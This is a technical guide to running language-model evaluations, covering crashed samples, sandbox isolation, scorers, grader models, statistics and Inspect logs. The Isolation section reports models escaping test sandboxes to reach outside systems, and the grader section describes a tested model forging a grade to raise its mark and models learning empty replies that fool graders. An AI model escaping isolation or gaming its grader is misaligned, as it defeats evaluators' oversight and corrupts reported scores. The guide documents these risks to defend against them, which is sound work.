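| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 300 ÷ 480 | 62.5% |
| Count them as wrong | 300 ÷ 500 | 60.0% |
| Rerun them, with 12 correct | 312 ÷ 500 | 62.4% |

Leaving the crashes out gives almost the same score as rerunning them, but only because the crashed samples were about as hard as the others. If the model had solved just two of them on the second try, the full score would have been 60.4%. Crashes often affect harder samples. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment, most tasks that crashed under strict memory limits would have failed anyway, so leaving them out would have inflated the score.

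By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first sample that ends with an error. If the evaluator allows errors in up to 10% of samples, this run finishes, because only 20 of its 500 samples (4%) crashed. Inspect leaves those samples out of the score, which gives 62.5%. With "score_on_error" turned on, the scorer marks whatever each agent had done before the crash, which would usually add 20 wrong answers and lower the score to 60%.

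Some published results are missing samples too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 334 of those 477 problems, its score would be 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could range from 66.8% to 71.4%.

When samples are repeated, Inspect can report the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. Until a fix in May 2026, it gave a sample a perfect 1.0 if fewer than k of its repeats had a score, so crashes could raise the result.

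#### Whose fault was it?

Rerunning a sample is reasonable if the infrastructure failed, but an agent that broke its own environment should not get another chance. Benchmarks separate the two cases differently. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on maintaining computer systems, separates them by whether the agent had started work. If set-up fails, the attempt is not scored and a new one begins. Once the agent starts, every attempt counts, and an agent that damages the system so badly that the grading code can't run gets zero. This rule is easy to apply and hard to exploit, but it can penalize an agent for an outage it didn't cause.

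*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making programs run faster, decides which runs to replace by why they failed. It reports 768 scored runs, three for each of eight agents on each of 32 tasks. Another 341 runs had no score because of API failures, cancellations or other infrastructure errors, and new or continued runs replaced them. Scores never affected which runs were included, which prevents evaluators from rerunning a sample until they like the result.

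The cause of a failure can be difficult to judge. *Accelerate Bench* counts running out of memory as the agent's failure. That makes sense when the memory limit is generous, but on Anthropic's original cluster a brief spike in memory use could kill a container whose agent was about to succeed.

Confusing an infrastructure failure with an agent's decision can also distort the measurements. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), models manage companies in a simulated supply chain. When an API call failed, the simulation recorded that the company had ordered nothing and broken a rule. One model, Luna, had eight failed calls, which disappeared once the runner kept to the limit of 20 requests per minute. DeepSeek's failures were harder to classify. In seven of them, the model spent its entire 12,000-token allowance on hidden reasoning and never wrote an order. A bigger allowance might not help, so these failures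 probably belong in a report about the model, recorded as missing answers rather than as decisions to order nothing.

The runner can also fail to call the scorer. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports this error in a test of the HAL Generalist scaffold with a simulated user. The code graded a conversation only if the agent transferred it or the simulated user ended it, and recorded every other conversation as a failure. Correcting the error raised the scaffold's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed a 13-point gap with a rival.

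When many runs are missing, no way of handling them is very satisfactory. *Benchmarks as Software* excluded about 27% of its runs from the failure analysis because of infrastructure errors. If an agent passed 60% of the remaining 73%, its pass rate without those errors could have been anywhere from 44% to 71%. Reporting the number of crashes beside the score lets readers work out this range.

### Isolation

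A sandbox has to keep the agent away from the outside world, the evaluator's computer and the grading material. Failures can cause real harm and make the score meaningless.

Network access is easy to get wrong because defaults differ between setups. If a task has no Docker Compose file, which describes how to set up its containers, Inspect creates one that blocks the network. A file supplied by the evaluator replaces all of those settings, and Docker then allows outgoing internet connections unless the new file also blocks them. Supplying a file just to add a memory limit could therefore give an offline test internet access. Given the same file, Hawk, a platform for running Inspect evaluations from the independent evaluator METR, normally denies internet access when it runs on Kubernetes. Moving an unchanged task between the two systems can therefore change what the agent can reach.

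Anthropic has reported four incidents in which a misconfiguration connected cybersecurity tests to the internet and Claude models gained access to real outside systems. Three were first disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models being tested in July got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached parts of the company's research infrastructure.

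Access to the evaluator's files also puts later samples at risk, because an agent that can write to a folder on the host might edit the configuration file that sets up the next sandbox. Since October 2026, Inspect has blocked Docker sandboxes from writing to the host by default. Evaluators can still share folders as read-only or copy files into the sandbox. UK AISI also cautions against relying on a restricted user account inside the container, because a capable model may gain full control of the container.

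The first step in protecting the grading material is to keep answers out of the sandbox. In a capture-the-flag exercise, Inspect can place the hidden string in a second container that the agent must break into to succeed. The scorer's code runs outside the sandbox, but it may need to run tests inside, where the agent could have altered them. Copying in fresh tests after the agent stops reduces this risk.

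In a coding task, the answer may also be in the project's version history or on a public website. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, restricted access to both on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

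## The scorer: from outputs to marks and from marks to a reported number

A scorer extracts an answer from each output, compares it with the target, combines the marks when a sample has several repeats, and aggregates the results over all samples. lm-evaluation-harness's *Scoring & Metrics* calls the last three steps "score", "reduce" and "aggregate", and treats extraction as a filter that runs before them. Each step can reasonably be done in several ways, so the same outputs can produce quite different scores.

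### Extracting the answer

Models rarely reply with just "18", so most scorers find the answer with a regular expression, a pattern describing the text to look for. lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* contains two patterns for a number that follows "The answer is". One accepts any run of digits, full stops and commas, while the other also requires the run to end in a digit. The first pattern extracts "18." from the sentence "The answer is 18.", while the second extracts "18". The extra full stop makes an exact match with the target fail unless the comparison ignores punctuation. Neither pattern matches "The answer is $18", because neither allows for a dollar sign.

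Inspect has ready-made scorers with different rules, listed in UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*. This is how four of them would mark three replies to Janet's question, where the target is "18":

| Scorer | What it accepts | "ANSWER: 18" | "18 dollars a day" | "She makes $180" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| includes() | The target anywhere in the reply | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| match() | The target at the end of the reply | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
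| answer() | The target after "ANSWER:" | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| exact() | The target as the whole reply | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Only includes() accepts the correct answer in the second reply, but it also accepts the wrong one in the third.

Evaluators often distinguish strict extraction, which accepts only the format the prompt asked for, from flexible extraction, which also accepts others. A flexible rule might take the last number in the reply, but it would then extract 15 instead of 18 from "$18, up from $15". The lm-evaluation-harness can apply both kinds of rule to the same outputs and report two scores. A large gap between them usually means the model has trouble with the format.

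The labels can be misleading, though. In one example from the harness's guide, the pipeline named "flexible-match" ignores capital letters but has no extraction step, so the reply "The answer is 18" would fail it but pass the "strict-match" pipeline.

A scorer can also try several patterns in order. The one in *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) first looks for the full phrase "Final answer is", then for looser phrases, and finally for any number. The last pattern could pick up a number that the model didn't intend as its answer, so the researchers inspected the items by hand and found no such errors. Anyone who reuses the patterns on a new model should probably repeat the inspection, since models end their replies differently.

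### When a correct answer looks wrong

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows how much damage a strict scorer can do. Part of the leaderboard tested models on 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. The prompt contained five worked examples, and each reply had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The scorer extracted the answer, converted it into a mathematical expression with the SymPy library, and compared it with the target. It made mistakes at all three steps:

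| Step | Example | What the old scorer did |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9" | Found no answer, because the required sentence was missing |
| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Kept only the 0 |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | Treated them as different numbers |

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced this scorer with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. On average, a model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. DeepSeek models almost tripled their scores, mainly because they usually put their answers in a LaTeX box that the old scorer couldn't read. Qwen models more than doubled theirs.

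The loss depended on the answer format each model tended to use, so correcting it changed the top 20 for mathematics drastically and moved some models up 200 places or more in the overall ranking. A uniform loss of 4.66 points would have left the ranking unchanged. A more lenient scorer may also accept some wrong answers, and Hugging Face didn't report how often this happens. But the listed failures are clearly correct answers in another form, so most of the gain is probably real.

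Marking a reply wrong for its format is a measurement error on a leaderboard that people read as a ranking of mathematical ability. It is reasonable when the prompt states the format clearly and the format matters to the user. One could defend the old scorer as a test of whether models follow instructions. Inspect's answer() scorer also marks a reply wrong if it lacks the required line, and UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts this as the model's failure.

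Other rule-based scorers make the same kind of mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys the programs that developers use to check answers during training, which work much like scorers. It cites a study in which rule-based checkers for mathematics were right at least 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers. For general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. Naming the checker isn't always enough to make a result repeatable. When another study rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

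### When a wrong answer looks correct

To avoid rejecting correct answers, scorers often normalise both texts before comparing them, for example by removing extra spaces and converting capitals to lower case. But normalising can remove too much. UK AISI notes that, until a fix on 6 October 2026, two of Inspect's scorers, exact() and f1() (which gives partial marks for overlapping words), gave a perfect score when a target normalised to an empty string. For example, if the correct answer was "?" and normalising removed punctuation, the model would get full marks, apparently whatever it wrote. Evaluators are probably slower to notice this kind of bug than one that lowers scores, because people usually read the outputs in response to a disappointing result.

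Numerical tolerance has a similar risk. An example in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* takes the last number in a reply and accepts it if it is within 1% of the target. The sample question is 18 × 7, which is 126, so the scorer would also accept 125 and 127. This tolerance would suit a physics problem with rounded constants better than multiplication. The scorer also reads "1,800" as two numbers, 1 and 800, and keeps the 800.

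### Ranking options by log-likelihood

Some multiple-choice tasks need no extraction because the model doesn't write anything. The adapter returns the log-likelihood of each option, and the scorer treats the highest-ranked option as the model's answer. lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics* includes two main ways to rank them. If x is the question and yᵢ is an option, the scorer chooses the option with the highest value of:

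- Plain accuracy ("acc"): log P(yᵢ | x)
- Length-normalised accuracy ("acc_norm"): log P(yᵢ | x) ÷ number of characters in yᵢ

Suppose the question is "What lies between Ireland and Canada?" and a model gives two of the options these values:

| Option | Log-likelihood | Characters | Log-likelihood per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | −6.0 | 5 | −1.2 |
| the Atlantic Ocean | −9.0 | 18 | −0.5 |

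The plain rule chooses Spain, because −6.0 is higher than −9.0. The normalised rule chooses the Atlantic Ocean, because −0.5 is higher than −1.2. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, but it earns a mark under only one rule.

The plain rule tends to favour short options, since each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. Dividing by length corrects for this but can overcorrect. After "Missis", the rest of "Mississippi" is almost certain, so the last letters add to the length but barely lower the probability. Neither rule is best for every benchmark. The lm-evaluation-harness reports both by default for multiple-choice tasks, so a paper that gives only "accuracy" should specify which rule it used. When the options are single letters, they all have the same length and the two rules always agree.

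A third rule, "acc_mutual_info", subtracts the log-likelihood that the option has without the question. Suppose "Spain" scores −7.0 on its own and "the Atlantic Ocean" scores −14.0. The question then raises the first by 1.0 and the second by 5.0, so the scorer chooses "the Atlantic Ocean". This removes the advantage of common phrases but requires a second request for every option.

### Running tests and checking the final state

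A scorer for programming problems can run the model's code against tests, so it doesn't matter how the model wrote the program. But the tests cover only some inputs. A function that should return the largest number in a list but returns the last one passes a test with the list 1, 2, 3. Test-based scorers therefore tend to accept wrong answers, unlike rule-based scorers for mathematics, which tend to reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, which lowered pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%.

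Additional tests can be wrong too. For MBPP, another set of short programming problems, researchers inspected programs that had passed the original tests but failed an extended set. Only about half were actually wrong.

Tests for larger projects have the same weakness. In 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker searching for bad repairs found one that passed the tests. An agent trying to fix the fault should produce such repairs much less often.

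For many agent tasks, the scorer has to examine the environment's final state, such as the reservation database in Anthropic's flight example. UK AISI's *Scoring* mentions custom scorers that inspect a sandbox this way. Checking the final state accepts any route to the right result, which is an advantage over comparing the agent's steps with a reference solution. But the scorer detects only the problems its author thought of. If it checks only for one reservation, an agent that makes the booking and also cancels another passenger's seat gets full marks.

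### Grader models

Exact rules don't help much when the answer is a paragraph. The best automatic tools for deciding whether two texts mean the same thing are the language models under evaluation, which Biderman and colleagues call the "Key Problem" of evaluation. Many evaluators accept this and use a grader model.

UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes how Inspect's model_graded_qa() works:

1. The scorer fills a template with the question, the reply, the target and the grading instructions.
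2. The grader model reasons about the reply and finishes with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect.
3. The scorer extracts the last grade in the grader's output.

Inspect uses the last grade in the grader's output because the grader may quote an earlier one from the model's reply. The model under test writes part of the text that the grader reads, so it could try to influence its own mark, for example by writing a fake end to its reply followed by a favourable grade. To make this harder, Inspect puts a random code, created after the model has replied, at the start and end of each field in the grading prompt. This makes every grading prompt different, so the grader's cached replies can't be reused and scoring the same outputs again may give slightly different marks.

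Inspect uses the grader the evaluator names in the scorer, or else the model assigned to the "grader" role. If neither is set, the model under test grades its own outputs. This default is convenient for trying out a task but bad for comparing models, because each model then has a different grader. A lenient model could score higher than a better but stricter one. The evaluator can mark the role as required, which makes Inspect stop with an error when no grader is assigned.

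The grader normally runs with its provider's default settings, often at a temperature of 1.0, so a borderline reply may pass in one run and fail in the next. UK AISI recommends setting the temperature to zero where the model allows it, and repeating the grading several times to measure how much the grades vary.

A grader can also fail to give a readable grade. Inspect then leaves the sample out of the score, as it does by default with a crashed sample, because the model under test was not at fault. This can bias the score if the grader fails mostly on long or unusual replies.

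#### Agreement with people

The natural check is to have people mark the same replies. Raw agreement can look better than it is, because two graders who mark most replies correct will often agree by chance. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

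*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions about statutes, gives enough detail to calculate kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. The grader model and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The raters accepted 72.0% of the answers and the grader accepted 62.1%, so they would agree on about 55% by chance alone. Kappa is therefore about 0.74. In nearly all the disagreements, the grader rejected an answer that the raters accepted, often because it was accurate but not specific enough. As a result, GPT-4o's score was 9.9 percentage points lower than it would have been with human marking.

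Other graders are too lenient. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave 1.24, and kappa was only 0.144. For whether the source documents supported the answer, the averages were almost identical (1.67 and 1.63), but kappa was only 0.400. The grader and the people disagreed about many individual answers, and the differences cancelled out in the averages.

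In *Judge's Verdict*, a much larger comparison, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models and three human annotators mark the same 1,994 answers against reference answers. Pairs of human annotators reached an average kappa of 0.801. Twenty-seven models made the top tier, meaning their marks correlated strongly with the human marks and agreed with them about as well as another person's would. The newest or largest models weren't always the best graders. Llama 3 70B, for example, reached a kappa of 0.811, slightly above GPT-4.5's 0.806.

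Han and colleagues also explain why correlation alone is a poor test of a grader. If a grader gives every answer 0.3 points less than people do, its marks correlate perfectly with theirs, but every mark is wrong. This may not matter for ranking models, but it does for a statement such as "the model answers 80% of questions correctly".

A reference answer makes the grader's job much easier. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared several ways of scoring a small Qwen model on MATH. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which resembles kappa, and took Math-Verify's marks as the truth:

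| Scoring method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the questions | 0.26 |

A tiny model with the answer key did better than a model hundreds of times larger without it. These figures don't measure agreement with people, because a program supplied the correct marks. But Chandak and colleagues marked replies to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond by hand, and recent grader models with reference answers agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with one another.

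Multiple choice did badly because a model can often eliminate wrong options without being able to produce the right answer. To show how much the options reveal, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose an option without seeing the question. It got 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would give 10%.

These studies don't support a single figure for how reliable grader models are. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, reports 92.67% agreement on 300 answers, but that figure applies to its own questions and grader. UK AISI recommends starting with 50 to 100 human labels for the evaluation at hand, which is enough to detect a serious problem but not to measure agreement precisely. If a grader agrees with people on 90 of 100 answers, the true rate could easily be 85% or 95%.

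#### Panels and tricks

Inspect can use several graders and take the grade that more than half of the whole panel agrees on. If one of three graders gives no readable grade and the other two disagree, the sample stays unscored. The benefit of a panel is limited because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent graders.

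They also cite experiments in which researchers replaced replies with a single symbol, such as a colon, or a generic opening phrase. Llama 3 70B accepted these empty replies 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. A model under test is unlikely to reply with a colon by accident, but one trained against a similar grader may learn to do so even if its developer didn't intend it. It is therefore worth testing a grader on empty and nonsensical replies before trusting it.

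### Combining repeats

Before combining marks, the scorer turns them into numbers. Inspect converts "C" to 1, "I" to 0 and "P", for a partly correct answer, to 0.5. It converts strings it doesn't recognise to 0, so a scorer that returns "pass" and "fail" gives every model a score of zero unless the programmer specifies how to convert them.

When a sample has several repeats, the scorer then has to reduce their marks to one value. Suppose a model attempts a problem five times, and the results are wrong, right, right, right, wrong:

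| Reduction | Value for the sample |
|---|---|
| First repeat only | 0 |
| Mean | 0.6 |
| Most common mark | 1 |
| At least one success in five | 1 |
| Success in all five | 0 |

The lm-evaluation-harness guide gives the first repeat as its default reduction, while Inspect uses the mean, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. Over many samples, both estimate how often a single attempt succeeds, but the mean is more precise because it uses all the replies. An evaluator who runs 64 repeats and forgets to change the lm-evaluation-harness default discards 63 of them. However, the harness's source code registers exact_match, a common metric for written answers, with a different reduction called pass@k. It is safer to set the reduction explicitly.

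The other rows in the table measure different things. Taking the most common result measures a system whose answer is chosen by a vote among its attempts. One example in the lm-evaluation-harness documentation generates 64 replies to each GSM8K problem and reports three scores, based on the first reply, a vote among eight replies and a vote among all 64. Only the first score is comparable with an ordinary single-attempt score.

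#### pass@k

The chance of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c succeed, the usual estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With ten attempts and three successes, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate for pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

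A simpler method calculates 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 from the observed success rate of 0.3, but its result is too low on average. The formula above is correct on average if the attempts are independent.

Inspect also offers a stricter measure, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For the same ten attempts and k = 2, it is C(3, 2)/C(10, 2) = 3/45, or 0.067, while pass@2 is 0.533. Pass@k makes sense when something can check the attempts and pick a good one, as a test suite does for code. The stricter measure is better for a customer-service agent, which has to get every case right without a second try. Readers can't interpret 0.533 or 0.067 unless the report names the measure, because both describe a model that succeeded on 30% of its attempts.

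Custom metrics can break when an evaluator adds repeats. Inspect combines the values of the marks but keeps only the first repeat's metadata. If a metric reads its numbers from the metadata, it uses only the first repeat and raises no error.

### Averaging over samples

Most benchmarks report a mean, but there are two ways to calculate it when the questions belong to groups. A micro average gives every question equal weight, and a macro average gives every group equal weight. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of 100 questions on one subject and 80% of 1,500 questions on another. The micro average is 1,260 out of 1,600, or 78.8%, and the macro average is 70%.

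MMLU's subjects differ in size, and Biderman and colleagues report that the choice between micro and macro averaging changes its scores by several percentage points. They treat the micro average as correct because the benchmark's official code uses it. Papers often don't specify which average they used, so readers have to work it out from the subject scores, if the paper gives them. When Inspect reports results by group, it also uses the micro average for the overall figure unless the evaluator asks for the macro average.

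A macro average is the better choice when every subject matters equally and the number of questions in each is an accident of how someone collected them. But it gives subjects with few questions as much weight as the rest, and their scores are the least certain.

### The standard error

A score from 500 questions would have been somewhat different with another 500 of the same kind. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. When every mark is 0 or 1, the formula is:

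SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. If a model gets 300 of 500 right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 60% score, from 55.7% to 64.3%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

The standard error formula fails at extreme scores. If a model gets 50 out of 50, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. Inspect also offers the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from about 93% to 100%.

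The standard error doesn't include the scorer's mistakes. In the legal study, strict grading lowered the score by 9.9 points, and adding more questions would have made the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

#### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. In an extreme case, a test has 100 passages with five questions each, and a model gets either all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong. The test has 500 questions but only 100 independent results, so at 60% correct the standard error is 4.9 points, not 2.2.

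Real tests lie between this extreme and full independence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which measures how closely results within a group go together:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group, sᵢ is the mark on question i, and s̄ is the average mark. If two questions in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the product of their differences from s̄ is usually positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, these products roughly cancel out, leaving the ordinary error.

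Miller calculated both versions from real results for Anthropic models:

| Benchmark | What forms a group | Ordinary error | Clustered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |

For DROP, the correct standard error, which accounts for groups of related questions, is three times the ordinary one, so a two-point gap between models could look conclusive when it isn't. For RACE-H, grouping hardly changes the standard error. In Inspect, the evaluator has to name the metadata field that defines the groups.

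Repeated answers to the same question also form groups. If a model answers 500 questions five times each and gets 60% correct, treating the 2,500 replies as independent gives a standard error of about 1.0 point. The evaluator should first average the repeats for each question, then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages.

### New questions and new runs

Rerunning the same questions measures only the variation that comes from chance in the model's replies, while the standard error over questions also includes variation from the choice of questions. A model that always gives the same answers might score 60% in every run, but its score would still change with a new set of questions, so the standard error is still 2.2 points. If a model instead has a 60% chance of success on every question, all the variation comes from chance in its replies, and new questions add none.

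Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources:

Total variance = variance between questions + variance between replies to the same question

Which kind of variation matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Wang gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions, where only the variation in replies matters because the learner needs to know those questions and no others. Most benchmarks are supposed to measure a wider ability, so the variation between questions matters too. An evaluator who runs a benchmark five times and reports only the spread of the five scores has left out the variation between questions.

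With one reply per question, the ordinary standard error already includes both sources. Repeats reduce only the second. Miller works through a case where the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance between replies is 1/6. With K replies per question, the total is 1/12 + 1/(6K). For 500 questions, this gives:

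| Replies per question | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 1.3 points |

After about four replies, additional questions are a better use of money, if the benchmark has any left.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the variation between replies, even though it takes fewer replies than averaging over repeats. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, it always answers a question with a 60% chance correctly and one with a 40% chance incorrectly. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single reply at the original temperature. The score is therefore no more precise, and repeats can no longer reduce the variance. Lowering the temperature can also change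 the score. If the chances are spread evenly from one third to 1, the average score rises from 67% at the original temperature to 75% at zero.

#### Comparing two models

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions, and A gets 300 right while B gets 315. They differ on only 35 questions, with B right on 25 of them and A on 10. A paired comparison uses the difference on each question, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for B's lead of 3 points. The lead is two and a half times the error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Treating the two scores as independent ignores the fact that most questions are easy for both models or hard for both. It gives a standard error of about 3.1 points, which would mean that B's lead could easily be chance.

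Wang measured how much this helps, using millions of marks from many benchmarks. For two typical models on HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired comparison can reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many replies lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps so much because, once the comparison is paired, variation between replies is usually larger than variation between questions.

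A leaderboard with one error bar per model can't show the paired error, because that error depends on the two models the reader compares. Calculating it requires both models' marks on every question.

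## The logger: what is recorded and what can be done with it

The logger records each model's score on every question, along with the settings, outputs and events behind that score. Paired comparisons between models need these per-question scores. If the log is complete, an evaluator doesn't have to run the model again to correct a faulty scorer or to find an agent that copied its answer.

### Inside an Inspect log

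Inspect writes one log for each task in a run. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for the format, describes these main parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| status | "started", "success", "cancelled" or "error" |
| eval | The specification: task, dataset, model, limits, code revision and package versions |
| plan | The solvers in order, with their arguments, and the generation settings |
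| results | Each scorer's metrics, with the number of samples behind them |
| stats | Start and end times, and the tokens each model used |
| error | The message and code trace for an error that stopped the run |
| samples | The full record of each sample, including its events |
| reductions | The combined mark for each sample that has repeats |
| config_updates, log_updates | Changes that people made during or after the run |

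A log with the status "started" comes from a run that is still going or has crashed. The UK AI Security Institute advises checking for "success" before using any results. Even a successful run can have missing samples, because the evaluator may have allowed some errors. The results therefore include the number of samples that finished without an error and, for each scorer, the number it couldn't mark. In the earlier example where 20 of 500 samples crashed, the score of 62.5% doesn't show that any are missing, but the log would show that only 480 finished.

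The specification lists the arguments the evaluator supplied separately from the full set with defaults, which helps when a later version changes a default. It also identifies the commit of the task's code and flags any uncommitted changes, since someone who downloads that commit may then not get the code that ran. The dataset entry includes the location, the sample identifiers and whether Inspect shuffled the data. It has no field for the dataset's revision, so a reader must look for it in the task's code or arguments.

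Evaluators can change some settings during a run, for example by raising a time limit. The specification keeps the original value, and config_updates lists the changes, so anyone who reads only the specification could report the wrong limit.

Each sample's record contains the input, target, output and scores, along with the full conversation, the tokens and time used, and any limit that stopped the sample. It also lists any calls that a fallback model answered in place of the model under test, because the score then partly reflects the fallback model's performance. The record's events give a step-by-step history of the sample, including every model call and tool call.

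The logged history can be wrong. Before a fix on 25 October 2026, an agent that edited an old message could also change the logged inputs of earlier model calls, so the log showed text the model had never read. Another fix three days later stopped agents' commands from bypassing the transcript recording.

### The lm-evaluation-harness's two files

The lm-evaluation-harness writes a results file and, optionally, a file of samples for each task. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe both in *Every Eval Ever* because they wrote software to convert them. The results file contains the model's settings, each task's configuration, the metrics with their standard errors, the number of samples, the date and the harness's version. Each metric's name includes its filter, so the strict and flexible scores for the same outputs appear separately.

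The questions and replies are in the sample files, which exist only if the user turns on sample logging. Each line contains the request, the target, the reply before and after filtering, and the scores. It also has three hashes, which are short codes calculated from the dataset record, the prompt and the target. If two runs have the same record hash but different prompt hashes, they used different wording for the same question.

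A user who keeps only the results file can't rescore the answers or calculate a paired error. The sample files are enough for both in most tasks with one reply per question. An agent's run needs a longer record, which is much harder to store.

### Why agent logs grow so fast

An agent's scaffold sends the model the whole conversation again at every turn. Suppose each turn adds m kilobytes to the conversation, and the log keeps the full input of every call. After n turns, the log contains:

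m + 2m + … + nm = m · n(n + 1) / 2

The size grows with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 8 KB, these are the totals for one sample:

| Turns | Conversation | Log with every input in full |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 KB | 440 KB |
| 100 | 800 KB | 40 MB |
| 1,000 | 8 MB | 4 GB |

Almost all of the 4 GB is repetition. Inspect now stores each repeated message once and uses a short reference wherever it appears again, which removes the quadratic growth. It also switched to more efficient compression, zstd. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the two changes together shrink logs to about a tenth of their size on typical agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, and by much more on longer tasks.

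Inspect's default log format, .eval, is compressed and typically takes up an eighth of the space of the plain-text alternative, .json. A log can still reach several gigabytes, but software can read a single sample from an .eval file, or just the header with the settings and scores, without loading the rest.

To save more space, Inspect keeps the raw API request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that fail. The raw requests show exactly what the adapter sent, so an evaluator can check that a setting such as reasoning effort has the right form. An evaluator investigating the 400th call of an agent's run may need the `--log-model-api` option, which keeps every request and response. Even the full record covers only the harness's side of the exchange, so the raw request would probably have looked correct when Epoch AI's effort setting failed to reach Amazon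 Bedrock through OpenRouter.

### Using a log after the run

#### Resuming a failed run

An evaluator can restart an interrupted run by giving its log's name to the `inspect eval-retry` command. Inspect rebuilds the task from its recorded name and arguments, runs the missing samples, and writes a new log with the same task identifier, leaving the old log in place. Rebuilding works only for tasks written as functions with Inspect's `@task` label, because Inspect can't reconstruct a task that other code assembled at runtime.

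Evaluators can also discard results that look finished. If the transcripts show that ten samples ran in a broken sandbox, they can mark those ten as invalid and record why. Inspect's command for running sets of evaluations then retries the log automatically.

#### Rescoring stored outputs

Suppose a run used a scorer that rejected "18 dollars a day" as an answer to Janet's question. The evaluator corrects the scorer and applies it to the log with the `inspect score` command. The scorer marks the stored outputs again and produces new metrics, without any new calls to the model under test. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* recommends developing a scorer in a similar way, by running the task once with scoring turned off and then trying different versions of the scorer on the same outputs.

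Rescoring works best when the score depends only on text in the log. A scorer that checks the sandbox's files usually can't run again, because the runner has deleted the sandbox. A model-graded scorer can run again, but the new calls to the grader cost money.

#### Repeating a run with the same configuration

UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a command, `inspect log export-config`, that turns a log into a configuration file containing the task, model, solver, generation settings and evaluation settings. Passing this file to `inspect eval --run-config` starts a new run with the same configuration. This is more reliable than copying settings from a paper, though the evaluator still has to restore the old code, packages and data separately.

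Until recently, Inspect did not restore some saved settings correctly. Before a fix on 6 October 2026, it rejected an exported setting that specifies which tokens count towards the limit. Until 28 October, a response cache set never to expire had a one-week expiry when read back from the log.

#### Editing a score

If a grader model has marked a correct answer wrong, a person can change the mark:

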